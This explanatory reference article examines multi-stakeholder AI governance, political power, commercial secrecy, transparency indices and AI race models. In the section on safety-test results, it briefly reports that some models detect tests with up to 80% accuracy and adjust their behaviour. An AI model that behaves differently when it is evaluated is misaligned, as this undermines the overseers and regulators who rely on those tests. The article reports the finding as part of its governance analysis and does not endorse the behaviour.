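# Political power for multi-stakeholder AI governance against commercial secrecy and military competition

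## What multi-stakeholder governance is and why it needs political power

Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, technical experts and civil society (campaign groups, charities, unions) take part. Engineers, officials and businesses have run parts of the internet this way for decades, and since the late 2010s many organisations have tried it on artificial intelligence. The approach is attractive because AI companies know most about their own systems, only governments can make law, and the people who live with the results are often the first to notice harm. But most multi-stakeholder bodies cannot make binding rules, so a company that dislikes the outcome can ignore it or leave.

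The difficulty is greatest where participants have the most to lose. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have commercial reasons to keep what they know secret, and governments that see AI as a military asset have reasons to protect those developers. When interests are this strong, an agreement may have little effect unless somebody has political power, the ability to get a decision adopted and enforced over the objections of those it constrains.

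### Origins in internet governance

The standard wording for multi-stakeholder governance comes from the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Governments adopted it at the close of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that dealt partly with who should run the internet. The agenda uses a definition from a UN working group, WGIG, in which internet governance means that governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply shared principles, rules and procedures.

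The phrase about roles matters because, in the next paragraph of the Agenda, governments kept authority over public policy for themselves as a sovereign right. They assigned companies a role in technical and economic matters, and civil society a role "especially at community level". They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to all these groups, and mandated it to discuss, advise and, where appropriate, recommend. The Forum has no oversight function, and its proceedings are not binding.

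The UN General Assembly made the Internet Governance Forum permanent in 2025 but did not otherwise change how it works, according to *The Internet Governance Forum*, a commentary from APC, a network of internet-rights groups. Its author, who has attended almost every global meeting, values the Forum as a place to learn but wants someone to find out how much effect it has in the boardrooms of Alibaba, Nvidia or Anthropic.

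Some internet bodies have more power. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, also brings together companies, engineers, governments and users, but it can make the operators of domains such as .com follow its policies because they need a contract with it to stay in business. Few bodies that deal with AI have comparable leverage.

### Treaties, self-regulation and consultation

Three other arrangements often go by the same name. In a treaty, only states decide. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examined international AI initiatives up to mid-2025 and found that governments typically invite companies, academics and campaigners in at the start, then settle the text among themselves. When the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated its AI convention, governments excluded observers from the most sensitive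 stage at the request of the United States. At the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, a mixed group of experts drafted an input paper for the organisation's AI principles, which intergovernmental committees then reworked and adopted. Calling a summit or a UN process "multi-stakeholder" may therefore mean little more than that non-state groups were invited.

Under industry self-regulation, companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. The line between this and multi-stakeholder governance is blurred, since the right to take part is worth little to a group that cannot afford to use it. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on European law, describes the committee that writes technical standards for the EU's AI Act as formally open to academics and civil society but drawn largely from industry, because other groups lack the resources or do not know they can join.

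In a public consultation, the organizer collects opinions but keeps the power to decide. In 2023 Anthropic, a frontier developer, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an experimental version of its chatbot. Anthropic chose the question and could disregard the answers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that the exercise proved public drafting is technically feasible, but argues that no company document can supply the authority that democratic institutions confer.

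*The Last Vote* (2025) proposes that stakeholders move from being heard to deciding as the risk rises. It recommends comment periods and hearings where the risk is low, citizen panels where it is moderate, and, where it is high, "binding co-governance" in which stakeholder groups hold vetoes and rights of appeal. No frontier developer is known to have given outside groups such a veto over its models.

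### Two AI examples: who speaks, who votes, who enforces

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016 to work out good practice with researchers and campaigners. Partner organisations can contribute to its projects, but its board votes on decisions. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* summarises bylaws that require companies and non-profits to hold equal numbers of board seats. The original board had six non-profit directors alongside directors from Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat.

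Equal votes on that board decide what the Partnership does, but not what Google or Microsoft does. The Partnership can publish guidance on releasing a model safely, but nobody can enforce it. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 13 new partners and calls the organisation a trusted source of guidance and accountability, but a member company that ignores this guidance faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. A dissatisfied campaign group can only leave. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, did so in 2020, complaining that it had not seen the Partnership change how member companies behaved.

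The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a harder case. The Code details the duties that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, places on companies whose models can perform many different tasks. The European Commission invited companies, civil society groups and academics to join four online working groups, where they could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. It also gave model providers separate workshops with the chairs, reasoning that the Code was mainly addressed to them. More than 1,000 participants had contributed by the time the Commission published *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

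None of them had a vote. Thirteen experts wrote the text, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether it was adequate. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

Critics objected to the unequal access. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had found from lobbying papers and interviews that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) accuses the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records a milder complaint, from people who otherwise praised the process, that the pace and the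 technical knowledge required kept many from following it. Some of the extra access was planned, since the Commission had announced the provider workshops, and promised minutes of them, before drafting began. That makes it less a scandal than a standing feature of a method that gives more time to those who hold the information.

Even so, the Code is backed by the Act, unlike the Partnership's guidance. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign any of the Code.

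*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties on providers of the most advanced models also cover the risk of losing human control over them, according to *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states, not the thousand participants, created these powers when they passed the Act.

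### Three forms of political power

The most visible kind of power is direct influence, such as lobbying, votes, campaign donations and threats to sue. While the experts were still drafting the Code, the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to it, as Euronews reported. Companies and campaign groups, with very different budgets, also tried to influence the Code through position papers.

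A company has structural power when others depend on its investment, so officials take its likely objections into account even if it doesn't lobby. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that politicians treat business as more than one interest group among many because governments need growth and jobs, and private firms decide whether to supply them.

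In AI the dependence extends to knowledge. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, points out that a handful of firms control the cloud computing, data and labour needed to build large systems, and have also shaped what researchers count as progress. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman in Just Security, reports that all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022 came from industry. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. A regulator that wants independent advice has to recruit from a profession in which around 70% of new PhDs go to industry.

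Power over framing determines which questions people think are worth asking. Natorski found that international documents on AI repeatedly present the technology as inevitable, as the start of a new era, and as a balance of opportunities against risks. Governments that accept AI as inevitable can debate how to adapt to it, but can hardly debate whether to permit a particular system. Companies can benefit from this framing even if none of them planned it. Myers West disputes the claim of inevitability, arguing that the term "AI" has covered very different technologies over almost 70 years and that public policy could still change the direction of AI's development.

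### Why the few organise more easily than the many

Most people would gain a little from safer AI, while a few companies might lose a great deal from strict limits. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the few often win such contests. Suppose a rule is worth V to a whole group, one member receives a fraction F of that value, and securing the rule would cost that member C. The member gains by acting alone only if F × V is greater than C. In a very large group, F is close to zero, so each member does better by leaving the work to others, and it may never get done.

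Suppose a hypothetical safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion in total and bring 300 million people benefits worth $3 billion. Each developer would lose $200 million, enough to justify a permanent lobbying office, while each citizen would gain $10, too little to justify the afternoon it takes to study the bill and write to a legislator. The rule could easily fail even though its benefits are three times its costs. Like the citizens, the companies are tempted to leave the work to others, but with only five of them, everyone can see who is not contributing, and one may have enough at stake to fund the whole campaign.

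Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so by compelling members to contribute or by offering benefits that only members receive, such as the legal help or insurance that unions provide. The political scientist James Q. Wilson added that a politician or campaigner may take up a scattered public's cause to win votes or build a reputation, which spares everyone else most of the work of organising. The United States passed a strong clean-air law in 1970 even though its beneficiaries were spread across the whole population. Large groups are still at a serious disadvantage by Olson's logic, and anyone who hopes to limit AI has to explain how they would overcome it.

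John Kenneth Galbraith was more hopeful in *American Capitalism* (1952). He argued that concentrated economic power tends to create an opposing power, which he called countervailing power, among those who deal with it. For example, large retailers bargained down large manufacturers, and unions grew strong in industries with strong employers. He thought countervailing power sometimes needed government help to develop, and he saw support for weaker groups, such as the 1935 US law protecting workers' right to organise, as one of the state's main tasks.

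George Stigler, another economist, objected that two powerful parties may divide the gains between them at everyone else's expense. Similarly, in AI, a large customer or a ministry of defence may have plenty of bargaining power against a developer and use it to get a lower price or earlier access. That power helps the public only if the party that holds it wants limits on AI.

That mismatch between strength and motive is the "tragedy" in Chesterman's title. He argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. Companies could restrain themselves, but they profit from building more powerful systems. Governments could restrain companies, but most worry that strict rules would drive innovation abroad. Smaller countries and ordinary users bear the risks and have the most interest in regulation, but they have the least leverage. Chesterman suspects that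 large companies that ask for regulation do so partly to burden their competitors.

When he wrote, the AI Act was still a draft, but he allowed for exceptions in the EU and China, which he thought were large enough or determined enough to impose tough controls. The powers that the EU acquired in August 2026 make the European exception more substantial. They also suggest that a government might have both the leverage and the interest to impose such controls if developers want access to its market and it has comparatively few frontier developers of its own to protect.

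### The argument in six steps

Put together, these ideas yield a pessimistic argument:

1. Frontier developers hold the information that outsiders need in order to set and check limits, and they gain by withholding it.
2. Competition punishes a developer that holds back alone.
3. Military rivalry leads states to protect their developers.
4. Multi-stakeholder bodies cannot compel developers or states.
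5. Limits therefore require power from outside those bodies.
6. Such power comes only after a disaster.

The opening steps have respectable support. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) lists trade secrets, data sources and model design among the information that gives large companies their advantage in governance. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) warns that global rules face powerful opposing incentives because leading companies and major powers are competing for the rewards of AI. However, these are claims about motives, and people act against one motive when another is stronger, so evidence is needed to show how strong these pressures are in practice.

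The claim that multi-stakeholder bodies cannot compel anyone fits the Internet Governance Forum and the Partnership on AI. It only partly fits the European Code, because a regulator with legal power backed the drafting process, which had no power of its own. Under step 5, multi-stakeholder work can still be useful, but it depends on someone else's ability to enforce the result.

Most of the pessimism comes from step 6. Chesterman saw two ways out, changing the incentives or waiting for a crisis, and noted that governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency with Hiroshima and Nagasaki fresh in memory. A disaster here means a major accident that AI causes and people widely attribute to it, with mass casualties or comparable economic damage. The EU passed its AI Act without one, so AI regulation doesn't always require a disaster. It is still an open question whether limits strong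 enough to restrain a frontier developer or an army do.

Waiting would have drawbacks even if it worked. Chesterman cites the double bind that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

### Four tests for a counterweight

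A counterweight is a group or institution that can impose a burden or a rule that AI companies or armed forces would not choose themselves. Voters, state governments, employees, courts, insurers, investors and foreign governments could all be counterweights. The four tests for judging them are original to this reference.

One test of a candidate is whether it controls something that developers or armed forces need or fear, such as money, skilled staff, electricity, building permits, access to a market, an election result or a court judgment. The Partnership on AI controls nothing of this kind, whereas the European Commission controls access to a market of some 450 million people.

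Stakeholders may not be independent of those they would restrain. A regulator may rely on a company's engineers to explain the company's product, and employees may own shares that lose value if a launch is delayed. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

Some forms of political power last longer than others. A petition or a wave of public anger can force a concession within days, but companies keep lobbying after press coverage fades. A statute with a funded enforcement office can remain in force after public attention fades, though a later legislature may repeal the law or cut the office's funding.

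A group may have real influence over a public chatbot but none over secret or military work, such as a model that a company uses only internally or a classified contract with a defence ministry. Leverage is hard to use on work that is hidden. For example, an insurer cannot price the risk of a system it does not know about, and voters cannot punish a decision that no one has disclosed.

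## Commercial secrecy and what it denies to outsiders

Outsiders lack information about advanced AI for several reasons, only some of them commercial. A company may withhold facts because competitors could use them or because disclosure would harm the business, but also because criminals or hostile states could misuse them. Other facts are unknown even to developers, who cannot fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. A law that orders companies to publish what they know can overcome commercial secrecy, but it could do damage where the danger of misuse is real, and it cannot supply explanations that developers themselves lack.

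### Secrecy, security and ignorance

The sociologist Jenna Burrell published a widely used classification of algorithmic opacity in 2016. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), she traced opacity to deliberate corporate or state secrecy, the specialist skill needed to read code, and a mismatch between human reasoning and the mathematics of machine learning, which weighs a vast number of variables at once. *Data over dialogue* (2025) gives training data, test data and the training algorithm as examples of what developers may deliberately conceal.

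Burrell's category of deliberate secrecy includes both commercial and security motives, so classifying a secret this way does not show whether it is justified. Her point about code also implies that publication has limits, since an agency without technical staff could receive a model's complete records and learn little from them.

Companies have mixed motives for keeping model weights secret. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports the companies' argument that outsiders with the weights could retrain a model to get around its safeguards. A company that sells access to its model also has a commercial reason not to give the weights away. Publishing them would not make the model comprehensible, because even full access may not reveal what caused a particular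 output (Tran, 2026).

Commercial and legal motives explain most of the secrecy about training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to copyright lawsuits, which discourage developers from revealing what they copied. Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Google also cites security, saying that details of its data could help someone "poison" it by planting material that corrupts the model. Companies that publish their models' weights usually still withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

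Safety-test results are harder to classify. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 developers tested a model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. They suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Security may justify withholding some details, such as the exact questions that drew out instructions for a weapon. Even complete results would leave outsiders uncertain. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models can also detect tests with up to 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour.

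Outsiders know least about unreleased models, because a company can often keep a model's existence secret. It may do so to hide a product plan from rivals or to protect a powerful system from thieves, and outsiders cannot tell which. The company itself may not yet know what the model can do.

### Trade-secret law and the Loomis case

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not generally know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Most US states and the federal government use versions of this definition, and EU law is similar. Owners do not have to register a trade secret, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. A patent holder must publish the invention and loses the exclusive right to it after about 20 years. The owner of a trade secret can sue people who steal it or break a promise to keep it confidential, but not a rival who discovers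 it independently or works it out from a legally bought product.

In AI, a training method, a list of data sources or a record of failed experiments can all qualify as trade secrets. Legislators designed trade secret law mainly to deal with dishonest competitors and departing employees. It does not by itself excuse a company from a court order or a duty to report to a regulator. But a company can cite trade secrecy to refuse almost anyone who asks for information, and a court or agency must then decide whether to require disclosure.

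In a Wisconsin criminal case from before the current generation of AI, the court did not insist that a company disclose how its risk-scoring software worked. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge cited them, among other reasons, in sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him.

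A Wisconsin appeals court asked the state's Supreme Court whether this secrecy violated due process, the right to a fair legal procedure, by preventing defendants from challenging the tool's scientific validity, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Court of Appeals certifies issues challenging use of COMPAS assessments at sentencing* (2015). In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that the secrecy did not violate due process. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices agreed that judges could use the scores if they observed certain "limitations and cautions". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

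The justices reasoned that Loomis could check his own questionnaire answers and the public records that went into the score. They also barred judges from treating a score as the deciding factor. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by Equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, stresses that the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence. The justices still required written warnings about the tool's limits and, as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports, noted that Wisconsin had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population.

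Someone who can check the inputs to COMPAS but not its formula cannot verify the score. Rost points out that the justices could not verify the method either, although any reviewer with statistical training could have assessed it if given access. Later research found COMPAS only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting who would reoffend.

Outsiders still found evidence of harm. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk. They obtained scores from a Florida county under public-records law and compared them with later arrests, which they could do without the formula. Northpointe disputed their method. Public-records law gives outsiders no similar way to examine a system that only private companies use.

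Courts sometimes override trade secrecy. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court ordered Cybergenetics, which makes DNA analysis software, to disclose its code to the defence. The Wisconsin justices in *Loomis* could have required similar access but chose to rely on warnings.

### Confidentiality under the EU AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to keep what they learn about companies confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it from hackers and delete it once they no longer need it. The protection has exceptions borrowed from EU trade-secret law, including one for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

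Tran reads the article as permitting disclosure only when "strictly necessary" and objects that the Act does not define the phrase. The objection is fair, but the phrase limits what authorities may request, not what companies may tell the public. Tran also warns that firms can block access or delay enforcement by claiming trade secrecy with little evidence. That could be a serious problem for a regulator that must explain why it needs data it has never seen. The Commission's enforcement powers are too new for anyone to know how often companies will try this.

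The EU AI Act lets regulators learn much more about general-purpose AI models than campaign groups can. The Commission's AI Office can demand detailed technical documentation from developers. Businesses that build products on a model receive a narrower set, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public gets a summary of the training content, which the Act's preamble describes as comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, also to protect trade secrets. The Code of Practice only encourages companies to consider publishing more.

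### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large model on which people build many products. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

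The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports about their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on another six from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or add information, which raised the average by almost ten points.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
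|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average score since 2024 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, also says they raised the standard. The group of companies changed too, and fewer wrote their own reports, which tend to score higher because companies can reveal new facts in them.

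But some of the decline is real. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, and seven did in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined to take part.

The scores measure disclosure, not safety, and the most open companies do not have the most powerful models. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, a small sum by frontier standards. The companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used. IBM also sells mainly to other businesses, which want assurances about a model before they build on it, whereas few users of a consumer chatbot ask where its training data came from.

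For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same answer, that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google was more specific about why it declined to publish how much computation it used in training, saying the figure could give competitors an idea of its approach and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that refusal is due to security and how much to competition.

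### How secrecy weakens outsiders

Commercial secrecy hinders each step usually needed to restrain a company: showing a harm, proposing a rule that would prevent it, and checking whether the company obeys.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, describes opacity as a barrier to independent assessment and to deciding who is responsible. Ten of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. Some companies publish the footprint of an average query, but most do not disclose how many queries they handle, so outsiders cannot calculate the total. Campaigners can estimate it, but a company can dismiss their estimates as guesswork without disclosing the true figure.

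A precise rule also needs numbers. The AI Act places extra duties on models that it presumes to carry systemic risk, and the main criterion is whether training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In the Index, only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation their final training runs used. Independent researchers estimate the figures for other models, but legislators who rely on estimates may set the wrong threshold. Legislators can also use vague words such as "appropriate", which company lawyers will interpret in their clients' favor, or ask the developers for help, as the drafters of the EU Code did.

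Someone has to check whether companies follow the rules. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included protecting model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues cite research finding that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing this. Outsiders therefore could not know whether those 11 had kept their word.

These obstacles reinforce one another. Legislators who lack evidence of harm have little reason to demand the disclosure that might supply it. Lawsuits, securities filings and some state laws reveal some of the information, but usually after a company has made its main decisions.

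### Is opacity deliberate policy?

Tran argues that opacity in AI is now "deliberately cultivated through state policy, corporate practice, and techno-industrial competition", and is not just a by-product of complexity or a failure of governance. Companies profit from being first and think transparency would slow them down. Governments treat disclosure as a security weakness because they see AI as a strategic asset. If this is right, a campaign for disclosure has to overcome resistance from states as well as companies.

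The evidence about companies is good. Anthropic's 27 identical answers were a choice, and OpenAI also chose to stop naming its computing provider. Tran also cites the finding that open models trailed proprietary ones by five to twelve months as evidence that restricted access has market value. But the gap shows only that the closed models were better, not that secrecy made them better. Mozilla's more recent estimate of the gap is about four months.

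The case is weaker for governments. Tran cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example of oversight without full public transparency. But the order increased what the government could learn from developers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year before the paper appeared. Tran also says that a US agency endorsed limits on access to some model weights, but the quoted passage applies only if the government finds that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the agency advised against restrictions at the time. Half of the AI start-ups in one survey expected the AI Act to slow innovation, but the survey concerned the whole law, not its disclosure rules.

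The paper's main case studies, South Korea, Singapore and India, concern diplomatic ambiguity, which does little to explain why a developer conceals its training data. South Korea, for example, avoided committing itself fully to either the United States or China and obtained American waivers for its chip factories in China. Tran also acknowledges that the analysis of these countries does not assume conscious intent.

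There are counterexamples. IBM scored 95 in the same market where xAI scored 14, and Wan and colleagues conclude that current conditions neither force companies to be open nor stop them. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The evidence fits the more modest claim that companies choose secrecy and governments mostly let them, sometimes with legal protection. This is less discouraging than Tran's account, because governments could change their minds under pressure without giving up a settled strategy.

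### Arguments for keeping some secrets

Developers have a good reason to protect some information. Nobody can recall model weights after publication, and a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Some theoretical work also suggests that developers may take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. These arguments justify particular secrets, but companies use them broadly. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights, and Wan and colleagues think that this level of detail weakens security little, if at all. Only IBM and Writer published the total cost of a model, though it is hard to see the danger in doing so.

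If open models are about four months behind closed ones, withholding a closed model's weights delays misuse of similar abilities more than it prevents it. A few months could still matter to people who need to repair vulnerable software first. The security argument does not establish who should decide which secrets are dangerous, and at present the company that profits from them usually decides.

Others doubt that disclosure achieves much. Rost uses a standard account in which accountability requires information, a forum that can demand an explanation, and a body that can impose consequences. In May 2025 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more capable models, and outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. Everyone could read the new version, but no outside body had the authority to demand a justification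 or impose a penalty. Similarly, ProPublica had published its findings about COMPAS before the Wisconsin court allowed judges to keep using it.

Yet publicity did have some effect in both AI and criminal justice. Several jurisdictions restricted or withdrew sentencing tools after criticism, and the companies that took part in the 2024 Index each published new information on about 17 indicators. Disclosure is weak on its own, which is a reason to add enforcement but still keep disclosure, because power is hard to use on hidden work.

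The most promising compromise is confidential access, in which an auditor or regulator inspects the secret material and the public learns the conclusion. Courts can similarly let a defendant's expert examine source code under an order not to reveal it. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence about medical devices before companies may sell them, publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. It has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Tran favours a similar approach and points out that medicines regulators have never required a full explanation of how a drug works, only good evidence from trials and from later monitoring.

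The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models. Some developers have given it access to models before release, but Rost notes that it cannot compel them to do so, require changes or block a release. If a developer refuses access, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. The European Commission has more power, because it can demand access and fine a company that refuses.

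An inspector with legal power may still struggle to recruit independent experts, get misleading results from a model that detects the test, or never learn that an unreleased model exists. The public has to trust an official whose evidence it cannot see, and governments may keep the results of their own tests secret. A law could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to publish what access they requested, whether they received it and what they concluded, without revealing the company's secrets.

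## Why competition between developers discourages restraint

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to restrain a developer. Competition can also keep developers from restraining themselves, because managers who would like to go slower may fear that a rival will overtake them. Most of the evidence on whether restraint puts developers at a competitive disadvantage comes from mathematical models and laboratory games, since researchers cannot rerun the AI industry with fewer competitors.

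Competition discourages restraint when it becomes a race, where the prize for being first is so large that participants accept more risk to win it. In AI, the prize might be most of the market, or systems that speed up their owner's research until nobody else can catch up. Ordinary competition doesn't usually have this effect. For example, a carmaker loses some sales if it launches a model six months late, but many more if the brakes fail.

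Competition between AI companies can be more or less like a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures this by how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning. In a pure race, a one-year lead would make victory almost certain. If the lead made no difference, speed would earn no prize. Gan's main case falls between these extremes. Three companies that are level each have a one-in-three chance, while a company a year ahead of the other two has a 55% chance.

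An AI catastrophe also differs from faulty brakes in that it might hit every company, including the careful ones. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which a company would suffer the same catastrophe whoever caused it. The catastrophe then has no effect on the company's decision, and companies race however terrible the outcome would be. This follows only if one company's restraint makes no difference to the chance of disaster. In most other models it makes some difference, which gives companies a reason for restraint that rules can strengthen.

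### The Armstrong model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work starts from. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Greater safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

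Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth just under s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower overtakes if:

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe and still win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the same formula.

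With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. At e = 1 it chooses 0.2, and the risk is 80%. Both teams would gain from a rule that forced them to be completely safe, but neither has an incentive to follow it alone. At e = 0.5, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower without the rule. With it, the same team would still win, but the race would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower.

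More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that they shift resources towards speed as the industry becomes more fragmented. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dropping out would not protect them from a disaster that a rival caused, so they may as well try to win. In Gan's main case, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Mergers might therefore slow a race, but they would also leave everyone else with more powerful companies to restrain.

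### Rules for one competitor and rules for all

The Armstrong model has no regulator. The following extension, which is original to this reference, adds one by setting a minimum level of safety. It keeps the lead at 0.2 and enmity at 1, and lets the leader win ties.

If a minimum of 0.5 applies to both teams, the follower can no longer drop below 0.5 to overtake. The leader can then choose 0.7 and still win, which cuts the risk from 80% to 30%. If the minimum applies only to the leader, the follower wins by choosing a level just below 0.3, and the risk is about 70%.

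| Minimum safety level | Risk if it binds both teams | Risk if it binds only the leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 90% |
| 0.5 | 30% | about 70% |
| 0.8 | 0% | about 40% |

A mild rule that binds only the leading developer is worse than no rule, because the follower then wins by cutting almost all its precautions. A strict rule on the leader reduces the risk, because the follower can overtake while keeping more of its precautions. But the regulated company loses the race, so it will fight the rule. Opponents of American regulation make much the same argument about China.

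A minimum of 0.5 that bound only the follower would work as well as one that bound both, because the leader would choose 0.7 anyway. In this model, whether a rule works depends on whether it binds the competitor just behind the leader. That favours counterweights whose rules cover a whole market over those that can pressure only one company.

These results are stark because the highest score always wins, whereas Gan's model allows for luck. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, they spend half, and they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. The risk of catastrophe during that period is 75%. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. If only one lab kept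 to that pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%. One lab's restraint would achieve 27% of the common rule's improvement, and milder forms of restraint achieve 28% to 30%.

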